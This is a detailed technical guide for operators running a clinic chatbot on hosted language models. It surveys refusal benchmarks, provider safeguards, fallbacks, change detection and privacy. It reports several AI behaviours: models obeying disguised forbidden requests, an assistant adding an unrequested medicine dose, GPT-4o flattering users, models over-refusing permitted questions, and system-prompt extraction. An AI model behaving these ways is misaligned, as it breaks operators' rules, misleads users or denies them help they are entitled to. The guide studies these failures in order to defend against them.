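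Anthropic has described a similar order for its Claude models, with the company's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's requests. An operator may limit what Claude helps with but may not direct it to work against the users it serves.

An operator can therefore add prohibitions much more freely than it can remove them. This suits the clinic, whose rules are stricter than the provider's. If a poisons information service wanted frank answers about lethal doses, the provider's rules might override its system prompt.

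### How reliable the ranking is

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe why OpenAI finds this behaviour hard to train. A model that ranked two instructions wrongly looks the same as one that couldn't carry out the instruction at all. A model can also learn to refuse too much, which scores well on conflicts but makes it useless elsewhere. The team trained GPT-5-Mini on a new set of conflicts while a program kept generating fresh attacks. The model's average score on 16 tests of the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so by OpenAI's own tests it still failed about one time in 17. Unsafe behaviour in general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

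Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into a goal and the constraints on how to reach it. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of conflicting goals. Adding such examples made models follow the ranking better on tasks that were not in their training. A visitor who asks the clinic's assistant to do his algebra homework probably creates this kind of conflict, since he wants a different job done.

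The ranking also has no effect when instructions don't conflict. The model added a dose to its advice on fever even though nobody had asked for one. It failed to follow an instruction, which even a perfectly trained ranking would not prevent.

### Staying within a narrow role

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model with a narrow job keeps to it. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for medical appointment scheduling, a bank and a human resources department. Each prompt set out the role, the allowed and forbidden requests, a fallback reply and some examples. The team then asked each assistant 3,351 factual exam questions on subjects such as algebra and astronomy, once plainly and once after another model had rewritten the question to look like part of the assistant's job. They also asked each assistant 50 questions that it was supposed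 to answer.

The team ran the test on 20 open-weight models. The paper's introduction gives average failure rates of 12.24% for plain off-topic questions and 70.72% for disguised ones, but the paper's results don't support either figure as an average for all the models. The 12.24% is the mean for three large models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B). Those three failed to refuse 82.96% of the disguised questions, which is 70.72 percentage points higher than their rate for plain ones. Across the 12 models in the main results table, the English failure rates average about 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones.

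Hosted models generally did better, though the cheaper ones were erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused at least 95% of both the plain and the disguised questions. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions and 63% of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 37% of the disguised questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 8% of the plain ones. Providers have since replaced all of these models, but an operator choosing between a provider's flagship and a cheaper model should still expect them to differ in how well they follow instructions, as well as in how well they write.

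A clinic's assistant does no harm by solving an equation, but Lei and colleagues argue that a model which can't recognise an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with a complicated policy either. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because a model might answer a harmless algebra question and still follow a rule about medicines.

### Obeying an organisation's own prohibitions

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such rules directly. They invented eight organisations, including a car maker, a bank, a city government and a healthcare company, and gave each a list of permitted and forbidden content. The healthcare company's assistant is very similar to the clinic's assistant. It may explain approved treatments and give clinic locations, but it may not diagnose from symptoms, recommend prescriptions or adjust doses.

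Language models then wrote test requests, and other models checked them, leaving 5,920. Of these, 384 were ordinary permitted requests and 2,177 were permitted requests that looked suspicious, such as an urgent message about a collapsed colleague that only asks for the cardiac unit's phone number. Another 516 were plainly forbidden, and 2,843 were disguised forbidden requests.

The seven models in the main results answered between 97.5% and 99.8% of the ordinary permitted requests correctly. They correctly refused only 13% to 40% of the plainly forbidden requests and 3% to 20% of the disguised ones. (The results table gives the 13–40% range for plainly forbidden requests, although the abstract gives it for adversarial ones.) In the healthcare company's case, GPT-5 correctly refused one of the 60 plainly forbidden requests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 15 and Llama-3.3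 70B refused 28.

These figures are hard to reconcile with *OffTopicEval*, in which GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all of them. The kind of request partly explains the difference. An algebra question put to a bank's assistant has nothing to do with the bank, so refusing is the obvious response. A question about a dose is within the healthcare company's subject, where the system prompt also tells the model to be helpful.

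The rest probably comes from the settings and the scoring. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting to imitate a realistic deployment, while Lei and colleagues used the default. *COMPASS* also counts a reply to a forbidden request as correct only if it explicitly refuses and breaks no rule. Suppose a patient asks whether to double her blood pressure tablets, and the assistant replies that her doctor sets the dose and gives the surgery's number. The reply contains no forbidden advice, but a judge could easily decide that the assistant had answered the question and mark the reply as a failure.

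Scoring can't explain all the failures. The team sorted the failures on disguised requests by hand. For proprietary models, 61% to 65% were replies that began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content anyway. For open-weight models, 80% to 83% were replies that simply complied. The team published no such breakdown for the plain requests, so it's unclear how many of those failures would have worried the healthcare company.

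### One rule at a time, and several at once

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, score replies by their content. Their framework, COPAL, attaches two lists to each request *q*: *R*, what the reply must provide, and *F*, what it must avoid. If *H* is what the reply actually does, then:

error(*q*) = 1 if *R* ⊄ *H* or *F* ∩ *H* ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

A reply is wrong if it leaves out anything required or includes anything forbidden. It doesn't have to contain a refusal, and a blanket refusal is an error if part of the request deserved an answer.

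The team generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in all, and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For five models, they also split these requests into simpler ones that each involved a single rule. The models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the simpler requests. When the same rules applied together, the error rates rose to between 15.9% and 49.3%.

The single-rule result appears to conflict with *COMPASS*, where models failed on 60% to 87% of plainly forbidden requests. The difference in scoring probably matters more than the models' age. *COMPASS* measures how often a model refuses outright and keeps to the rules, while COPAL measures how often the content of a reply is wrong. COPAL's models are newer (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where *COMPASS* had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but DeepSeek-V3.2, the model with the 49.3% rate, dates from 2025 and also made few errors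 on single rules. The mix of requests explains little of the gap. COPAL's simpler requests test permissions as well as prohibitions, and models handle permissions well in both studies. But roughly half of the rules COPAL extracted from the policies forbid or withhold something, so the error rate on those would be below 10% even if every error fell on them.

The content of the reply matters most to the clinic, but an explicit refusal also has some value. A parent who asks for a dose and gets a paragraph about fluids may conclude that the child needs no medicine. If the reply is "I can't give doses, please ask a pharmacist", the parent knows where to go next.

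COPAL's low rates may be somewhat too low, because its automatic judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people found in 200 replies to the harder, multi-rule requests. Almost all the errors the judge did report (95.2%) were real.

The high error rates for combined rules may overstate how often models fail on ordinary requests, because the team selected requests that were likely to expose failures. In a smaller comparison, requests that a model wrote from the raw policies produced errors in 4.0% of cases, against 31.9% for those from the full method. The 33.1% average across all nine models therefore measures performance on hard cases. Length doesn't explain the difficulty, since the longest quarter of the requests produced about the same error rate as the shortest. The number of rules alone doesn't explain it either, because requests involving several rules that did not interact produced errors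 in only 1.3% of cases.

Real traffic shows the same pattern. The team had people label 1,000 exchanges from the chatbots of a company it calls Company M:

| Rules that applied to the exchange | Exchanges | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

Nearly half of the exchanges involved several rules, and those exchanges accounted for 79% of the errors. The figures cover only one company, but they come from human labels and ordinary customers, so they are probably a better guide for an operator than any of the artificial tests.

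A gated pipeline is poorly suited to requests that are only partly permitted. Suppose a mother writes, "My son has a fever, how much paracetamol can he have, and are you open on Saturday?" The clinic's rules permit an answer about Saturday and some general information about fever, but forbid giving a dose. A gate that returns only pass or fail must either refuse or approve the whole message. If it approves, the system prompt alone has to make the generator answer the permitted parts and withhold the dose. In COPAL's tests, models typically got only one side of such a task right, either leaking forbidden information or withholding permitted information.

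### Rewording the prompt

To make five models follow their instructions more reliably, Choi and colleagues added a firmer order to "immediately refuse to answer" anything forbidden. Separately, they added eight worked examples to the prompt, two for each kind of request. They also put a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, in front of the chatbot to allow or block each request, which makes it a gate, though the paper doesn't call it one. The table gives the average share of correct replies across the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

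| Method | Permitted, ordinary | Permitted, looks suspicious | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 99% | 89% | 28% | 13% |
| Firmer instruction to refuse | 99% | 88% | 27% | 13% |
| Eight examples | 99% | 86% | 32% | 19% |
| Separate model as a gate | 94% | 37% | 97% | 57% |

The firmer instruction did not help. The paper's text reports small improvements, typically of 1% to 3%, but four of the five models got slightly worse on plain forbidden requests. Examples helped a little on average, but the effect varied by model. On disguised requests, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 20% to 34%, while Gemma-3 27B fell from 19% to 12%.

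The gate made by far the largest difference, but it also stopped most of the permitted requests that only looked suspicious. The figure given in the text for disguised requests is again more favourable than the table, at over 96% compared with 54% to 61%. An operator with this kind of gate still relies on the system prompt to stop more than 40% of disguised requests, and it stops few of them.

Lei and colleagues had more success with a reminder placed after the user's message. It tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. Their reasoning is that the user's text, which comes last, weakens the effect of instructions that came earlier. The operator's software can add the reminder to every message without the visitor seeing it. The effect varied enormously between models:

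| Model | On-topic questions answered, before → after | Disguised off-topic questions refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 98% | 4% → 85% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85% → 86% | 24% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 99% → 98% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% → 57% | 37% → 94% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% → 37% | 18% → 69% |

The reminder nearly solved the problem for Llama, but Flash-Lite and Gemma began refusing a large share of on-topic questions. With the reminder, Mistral 24B answered 80% of on-topic questions in English but only 30% in Chinese and 19% in Hindi. A gentler version asked the model to restate the question in its shortest form before replying. It raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions to 75%, and Flash-Lite still answered 82% of on-topic questions.

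The same team split the prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time to test how much of it a model needs. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with only the first paragraph, 85% with six and 71% with all eight. Other models also improved up to about the sixth paragraph and then levelled off or slipped. The team attributes the effect to length, but each step also added different content, so the test can't separate the two. The results do show that a one-line system prompt is a poor choice and that adding text eventually stops helping.

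Further training might do more than any wording of the system prompt. Choi and colleagues trained small add-on weights on seven of their organisations and tested the result on the eighth, a telephone company. Correct refusals of disguised requests rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%, with little loss on permitted requests. An operator using a hosted model can do this only if the provider offers such training.

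### Choosing the prompt by the gate's label

If the gate returns a category, the software can keep a separate system prompt for each category and send the one that matches. The clinic might have one prompt for opening hours and directions, which contains the timetable and doesn't permit the model to discuss health, and another for general health information. SHIELD similarly attaches category-specific guidance to the request.

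COPAL's results suggest that removing a permission that conflicts with a prohibition would reduce errors. For example, if the prompt for opening hours doesn't invite the model to discuss fevers, the model should be less likely to mention a dose. Just shortening the list of rules would help little, because rules that don't interact cause few errors.

This approach has a weakness because requests often belong to more than one category, as nearly half of those in Company M's chatbots did. The mother's message about fever, paracetamol and Saturday, for example, fits neither prompt. The software could split such a message and handle the parts separately, or use a third, stricter prompt for mixed requests. A wrong label also does more damage now, because it gives the generator the wrong rules, so the software should use the strictest prompt when the label is uncertain.

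The software can use the same method to decide what information the generator receives. In COPAL, seven of the nine models did worst when they had to meet a condition, such as verifying someone's identity, before releasing information. They often released the information before meeting the condition. An operator can prevent this by leaving the information, such as appointment details, out of the prompt until code has confirmed the condition. Users can also sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, so the system prompt should contain nothing that the clinic would mind seeing published.

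### Templates and restricted outputs

A template is a fixed prompt with slots that software fills in. Liu and colleagues used one with four blocks for every company: the role and its setting, the full list of rules, a statement that the assistant has no tools, and a list of the actions it may take, such as answering, withholding, checking identity or passing the person to staff. The last block is worth copying because it gives the model options for a forbidden request besides answering it or refusing everything. A template also makes tests more useful, because if staff rewrite the prompt by hand for each page of a website, a result for one page is weak evidence about the others.

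Many providers let an operator restrict the output to a specified structure, such as a set of named fields with permitted values. The provider's software can enforce the structure by ruling out every token that would break it as the model writes. The model then can't produce a value that isn't permitted, however persuasive the visitor is.

For questions about opening hours, the clinic could have the generator return only one of ten codes, and the clinic's own software could print the prewritten text for that code. The worst outcome is then that the software prints the wrong text, and no dose can appear unless someone at the clinic has written one. For general health information, the structure might have fields for the topic, a short free-text explanation, and where to go next, with the last limited to the pharmacist, the clinic's phone line and the emergency number.

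A structure controls the format of an answer but doesn't make it true, so the model can still write "give him five millilitres" in a free-text explanation field. A length limit helps a little, because the unrequested dose in the fever example came after the draft had answered the question. As the structure gets tighter, the service becomes more like a menu of prewritten answers, and the clinic has less reason to pay for a large model.

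### Keeping conversations short

Models follow a system prompt less reliably after they have broken it once in a conversation. Lei and colleagues showed this with their human resources assistant. They asked each model a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then tested it again in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% on plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% on disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate on disguised questions fell less, from 95% to 70%.

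The starting figures are odd, because Llama refused only 4% of disguised questions on average across all 21 roles. Apparently, either the human resources prompt was much easier for it to follow than the others, or the questions differed. A good result in one role doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

Answering harmless questions first can also make a model less likely to refuse. With the bank's assistant, the team placed a growing number of permitted questions before an off-topic one. The assistant then answered disguised questions more often, especially with Gemma, although Qwen-3 hardly changed.

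The operator can limit this because its own software decides how much of the conversation to send with each call. The simplest measure is to start a new conversation after a few turns. The software can also leave out messages that the gate has blocked. If a later check replaces a draft with a fixed text, the history should contain the fixed text, since the model may treat the rejected draft as a precedent.

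Shorter histories make the assistant less useful because visitors refer back to earlier messages. If the software sent only the newest message, the assistant would not understand the mother who spread her question about a dose over three messages, which is what the clinic wants. But a father who described a rash two messages ago and now asks whether it is contagious would have to describe it again. Keeping the last three or four turns is a reasonable starting point for a clinic, provided someone tests the assistant at that length and not only on opening questions.

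## What the operator does not control in a hosted model

The clinic writes the gate's policy and the system prompt and can change either in an afternoon, but it does not control what the provider does with a request after it is sent. The provider may refuse a request that the gate approved, pass it to another model, or serve a model that behaves differently from the one the clinic tested last month. It also decides how long to keep the text.

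### The provider's own gate

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that can prevent the model from responding. The clinic's gate is then the first of two, and the second enforces the provider's policy. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the second gate's categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. Like Google's filter categories, these don't obviously cover the clinic's rule on doses.

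The second gate can still stop requests that the clinic permits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use it sooner. A clinic using Fable 5 that June might well have been unable to get answers about fevers and blood tests. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing. It listed symptoms and lab results among the topics that should now get through. Fable 5 still diverted toxicology requests that Anthropic considered dual-use, which is a problem for a poisons information service.

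Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. At the clinic, a harmless question about a vaccine could fail because a leaflet retrieved by the clinic's software contains a paragraph on how laboratories grow the virus. The clinic's gate could not detect this because it runs before the search.

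Two gates block more permitted requests than one. If the clinic's gate wrongly stops a share *b*₁ of them, and the provider's classifiers wrongly stop a share *b*₂ of those that remain, together they block *b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁) × *b*₂ of permitted requests. With rates of 4.3% and 1%, that comes to about 5.3%. The clinic can reduce the first rate by changing its gate's threshold, but it can't change the second except by complaining to the provider or choosing another model.

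### A refusal that looks like a success

A program calls a hosted model through an API, an interface for requests from other software. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request, the API still returns status code 200, which means success. The response indicates the refusal in a field called `stop_reason`, which is set to `refusal`. A second field, `stop_details`, normally gives the category of refusal, but the category can be empty, so Anthropic advises developers to check `stop_reason`.

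Code that checks only for errors will treat this as an ordinary reply. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the reply is empty. The clinic's output check finds no dose in the empty reply and passes it, so the visitor sees a blank box while the clinic's error monitoring shows no problem.

The classifier can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but many chat services display words as they arrive, so the visitor may already have read part of the advice. Holding the text back avoids this, and a clinic that runs an output check has to do that anyway.

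Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier refusals from failed input checks, which return error code 400, and from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. Refusals of the last kind, such as "I can't help with that", have a normal stop reason, so an operator who counts refusals by stop reason alone will miss them. According to the same guide, a refused turn left in the conversation will cause further refusals, so the clinic's software needs to remove it from the history.

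One refusal category, reasoning extraction, can affect an operator who has done nothing suspicious. The fixed output structure from the previous section might include a field called "reasoning", so that staff can see why the model chose a topic. Anthropic lists such a field among the common causes of this refusal. If the instruction is in the system prompt, every visitor's question could fail, however harmless. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the clinic has to change its prompt. It can still ask for a short explanation of the answer.

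### Which model answered?

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice about the switch. An operator calling the API gets only the refusal unless it has opted in to fallback. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5, describes this difference, which an operator can easily miss if its staff have tried the model only in the app.

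The operator can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Naming them is safer for a pipeline with strict rules, because Anthropic's choices can change and a system prompt that works on one model may work badly on another, as the tests of reminders and examples showed. The clinic should run its tests on every model it names. It should also expect some refusals to remain, because the API does not attempt the fallback when the substitute model is overloaded.

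A clinic that has opted in needs to know which model wrote each answer. The response contains three pieces of evidence: a top-level field called `model`, a marker in the content where one model took over from another, and a list of attempts called `usage.iterations`. For replies sent in one piece, they combine as follows.

| What happened | `model` field | Marker in the content | List of attempts |
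|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | Requested model | None | No fallback entry |
| The requested model declined and another answered | Fallback model | Present | One entry for each model |
| A later turn went straight to the fallback model | Fallback model | None | Fallback entry only |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. After one fallback, Anthropic's API stores for about an hour which model served the conversation and sends later turns directly to that model. The content of those turns has no marker because no model declined them. Code that counts markers would record one fallback in a ten-turn conversation even if the substitute wrote nine of the answers. The routing is also "best-effort", so the requested model may resume answering at any point.

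The `model` field is enough to identify which model answered in a complete reply, but not always in a streamed one. If the requested model declines partway through a streamed answer, its name has already appeared in the opening message, and the substitute continues from the partial text. The code then has to read the marker and the list of attempts that arrives at the end. It should also check the stop reason, because a fallback entry appears even when every model in the chain has declined. The log should record both the model the clinic requested and the model that answered.

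Official sources don't fully agree on what a response reveals. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to one of its testing tools, states that the API does not report why the first model declined once another has answered, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category inside the marker. Anthropic may have added the detail later. An operator can check which is right by looking at a few real responses.

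Ignoring fallbacks also distorts tests. In UK AISI's tool, a refusal with no fallback normally scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. With a fallback, the score combines two models' results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it, and the combined rate was 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. The gap between the two pass rates doesn't measure the difference between the models, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

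### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reroutes some requests to a different model in at least one product. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, that send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. The request logs record which model responded. At first, OpenAI applied some of these checks to whole accounts, so an affected customer could lose the stronger model for ordinary work too. It planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

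According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold in the API leads to a `cyber_policy` error and a temporary loss of access, with no substitute answer. For other risks, OpenAI may hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks, and the reply never starts if those checks fail. An operator can attach a stable code for each user, which helps OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. The clinic's visitors are anonymous, so it could only give each browser session a random code.

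Google's filters on its Gemini models have traditionally blocked flagged text without rerouting it. A blocked prompt returns a block reason, and an answer stopped partway has a finish reason such as `SAFETY`. An operator who moves to a newer Gemini model should check whether its filters still only block flagged text.

Code written to handle one provider's refusals will therefore mishandle another's. Software that checks only for OpenAI's error code will miss a refusal that Anthropic returns as a successful response. Software built only for Anthropic's format will treat an OpenAI block as a network fault, and if it retries automatically, it will send more of the traffic that OpenAI has just flagged.

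### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

All of these safeguards leave some trace in the response. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with one that did not.

Fable 5's system card, published with the model on 9 June, described measures against using it to develop advanced language models, for example by building the software that trains them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage. Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests itself rather than pass them to another model, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were without notifying the user.

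The passage named three possible methods. Software could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could add "steering vectors", which adjust the numbers inside the model as it runs to push its output in a certain direction. Or Anthropic could train a small set of extra weights that changed the model's behaviour on these requests. In the response, an operator would have seen the normal stop reason and the name of the model it had requested.

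Anthropic argued that these users were already breaking its terms, and that enforcement would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break them. Researchers objected within hours, mostly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised, telling Goldman it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's system card of 11 June describes a visible safeguard instead, in which the app switches to an Opus model and the API returns a refusal.

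The company had disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, but it would not have disclosed which answers the policy affected, which was the objectionable part for an operator. A team that tested Fable 5 on a machine-learning task could have concluded that the model was bad at it, and nothing in the response would have shown that the answer had been weakened. The clinic would almost certainly never have triggered this safeguard, but the episode shows that a provider can selectively weaken answers without changing any field that an operator reads.

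The published rates for Fable 5's safeguards look inconsistent because they cover different subjects and use different denominators. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the visible safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival), triggered in under 5% of sessions. In the original system card, it estimated that the hidden safeguard, which covers only the development of language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

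A rate per session can also be far higher than a rate per request for the same safeguard. Suppose each request has a chance *q* of triggering it, and a session has *n* independent requests. The share of sessions with at least one trigger is then:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *s* is 5% and a session has 20 requests, *q* is about 0.26%. With 100 requests, it is about 0.05%. This conversion is rough because real triggers cluster. Someone who asks one question about toxins often asks another. These averages also don't predict the clinic's own rate, since a service devoted to health would have had a far higher rate at launch.

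### Changes that arrive without notice

Providers also change how models behave for reasons unrelated to any one request. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT to a version that flattered people and endorsed poor ideas, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its standard tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

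An operator can avoid most changes of this kind by calling a dated version of a model, which the provider promises not to change, instead of a name that always points to the latest version. Providers eventually retire dated versions, so the operator will still have to retest later. Providers can also withdraw a model abruptly. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 after their launch, and later restored it.

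A fixed version can still behave differently if the machines running it are faulty. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults from August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at the start of August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token.

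Customers had complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. The company acknowledged that its tests had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also differed between hardware platforms, so two customers using the same model could have had very different experiences. A clinic would have seen only a few odd answers and might reasonably have blamed its own prompt.

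### Testing for a changed model

An operator can look for changes to a hosted model by testing whether two sets of its answers could have come from the same probability distribution. Comparing just two answers is not enough, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random and can answer the same question in different words.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a reference model and to the hosted one, several times each. The test then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. Let *y* and *y′* be answers from the reference, *z* and *z′* answers from the hosted model to the same prompt, and *k* a measure of similarity, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. The test statistic is the squared maximum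 mean discrepancy (MMD), where E stands for the average:

MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2 × E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

If both models are the same, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers within a set, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose pairs within each set agree at 30 positions on average, but pairs across the sets agree at only 24. Then MMD² is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. To find out whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a value of at least 12.

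With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision, fine-tuning, or adding a watermark. A set of 25 prompts would require 250 calls to each model, which costs very little if the answers are short. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

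The clinic can't repeat that comparison for Claude or GPT, because it has no published weights to use as the reference. It can save a set of answers on the day it approves the model and compare later samples with those. This detects a change since that day, but it can't show that the model was the right one to begin with. The system prompt and settings have to stay identical. A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. A weekly test at the usual 5% significance level will also raise two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing has changed.

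Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests on text alone struggle when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the requests. The formula shows how bad this gets. If a share *ε* of the answers comes from an altered model and the rest from the original, then:

MMD²(mixture) = *ε*² × MMD²(altered model alone)

In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, *ε* was 0.16, so the signal would have been about 2.6% of its full size. The clinic would have needed about 39 times as many samples to detect it as reliably. When the fault began, *ε* was 0.008, and the clinic would have needed more than 15,000 times as many. No operator would run a test that large, so partial faults will mostly go unnoticed unless they produce something conspicuous, like Thai characters.

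Later methods mainly cut the cost or make the test harder for a provider to spot:

- Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, score each hosted answer and find its rank among answers from a genuine local copy. If the models match, all ranks are equally likely. The queries can look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise them and switch to the genuine model. The method needs the weights, which rules out Claude and GPT.
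- Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request one token and record the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates. They report detecting a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The provider has to reveal those probabilities, and not all do.
- Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output. They search for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model visibly shifts how often each appears. They report costs 30 times lower than those of existing methods, and found such prompts easily for models that do not reason at length before answering.

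The last approach is probably the most practical for a clinic's daily monitoring, provided it suits the clinic's type of model. But cheap, neutral prompts reveal only general changes. They would have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which acted on a narrow set of topics. The clinic should therefore also test its own questions about fevers, opening hours and doses, even though these need more samples.

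### Keeping patients' text from the provider

Each call also gives the provider a copy of the text. "My son has a fever" reveals little, but visitors to a clinic's website will type names, diagnoses and phone numbers without being asked.

How long the provider keeps this text can depend on the model. Anthropic announced at the launch of Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' platforms. It keeps the data to find attacks that spread across many requests, and it promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 as compatible with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the text after answering. An operator that upgrades to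 a stronger model may therefore break a promise in its own privacy notice, even if it changes nothing else in the pipeline.

OpenAI's standard terms have allowed it to keep API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with zero retention for customers it approves. For those customers, OpenAI adds checks that can reject individual cybersecurity requests, possibly in the middle of a streamed answer. It probably does this because it can't go back through their traffic later to look for a pattern.

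Retention terms also have exceptions. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stayed in force until that September. It did not cover API customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A clinic can avoid this risk to personal details by not sending them.

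Text patterns like GOV.UK Chat's can find phone numbers and email addresses, but they can't recognise "my neighbour's boy, the one who lost his leg last spring". Siyan and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, used a language model for this instead. The system works in three steps:

1. A small model on the operator's own machine rewrites the user's request as a new prompt without the personal details.
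2. The hosted model answers the new prompt.
3. The small model combines that answer with the original request and writes the final reply.

The team tested it on real chatbot conversations that contained personal information, taken from public collections. A language model acting as judge rated the best version's final reply at least as good as the hosted model's direct answer for 85.5% of requests, and worse for the rest, about one in seven. On average, 7.5% of the personal details in a request still reached the hosted model. At that rate, if the clinic received 1,000 messages a day with two personal details each, about 150 details a day would reach the hosted model.

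Medical questions may be harder than that average suggests. Answering a question about a fever rarely requires the child's name, but it often requires the child's age, other illnesses and recent travel, which together can identify a child in a small town. A rewriter that removes these details makes the answer vaguer and may remove the fact that made the case urgent, but keeping them means sending the information the family would most want to protect. The clinic could tell its rewriter to change "born on 3 March 2023" to "a three-year-old" and leave the symptoms alone, which keeps most of the medical value.

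In this design, the gate has to check the rewritten prompt as well as the visitor's words. The output check must run after the small local model, because that model writes the final reply and can introduce a dose that was not in the hosted model's output. The clinic also needs its own machine to run the local model.

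## Checking the answer before the user sees it

A gate checks what a visitor asks for, but any harm comes from the generator's answer, which often contains more or less than the visitor asked for. The gate permitted the question about the boy's fever, yet the draft answer added a dose. In another case, a parent may ask for a dose and be told only that a pharmacist can advise.

### When the request and the answer don't match

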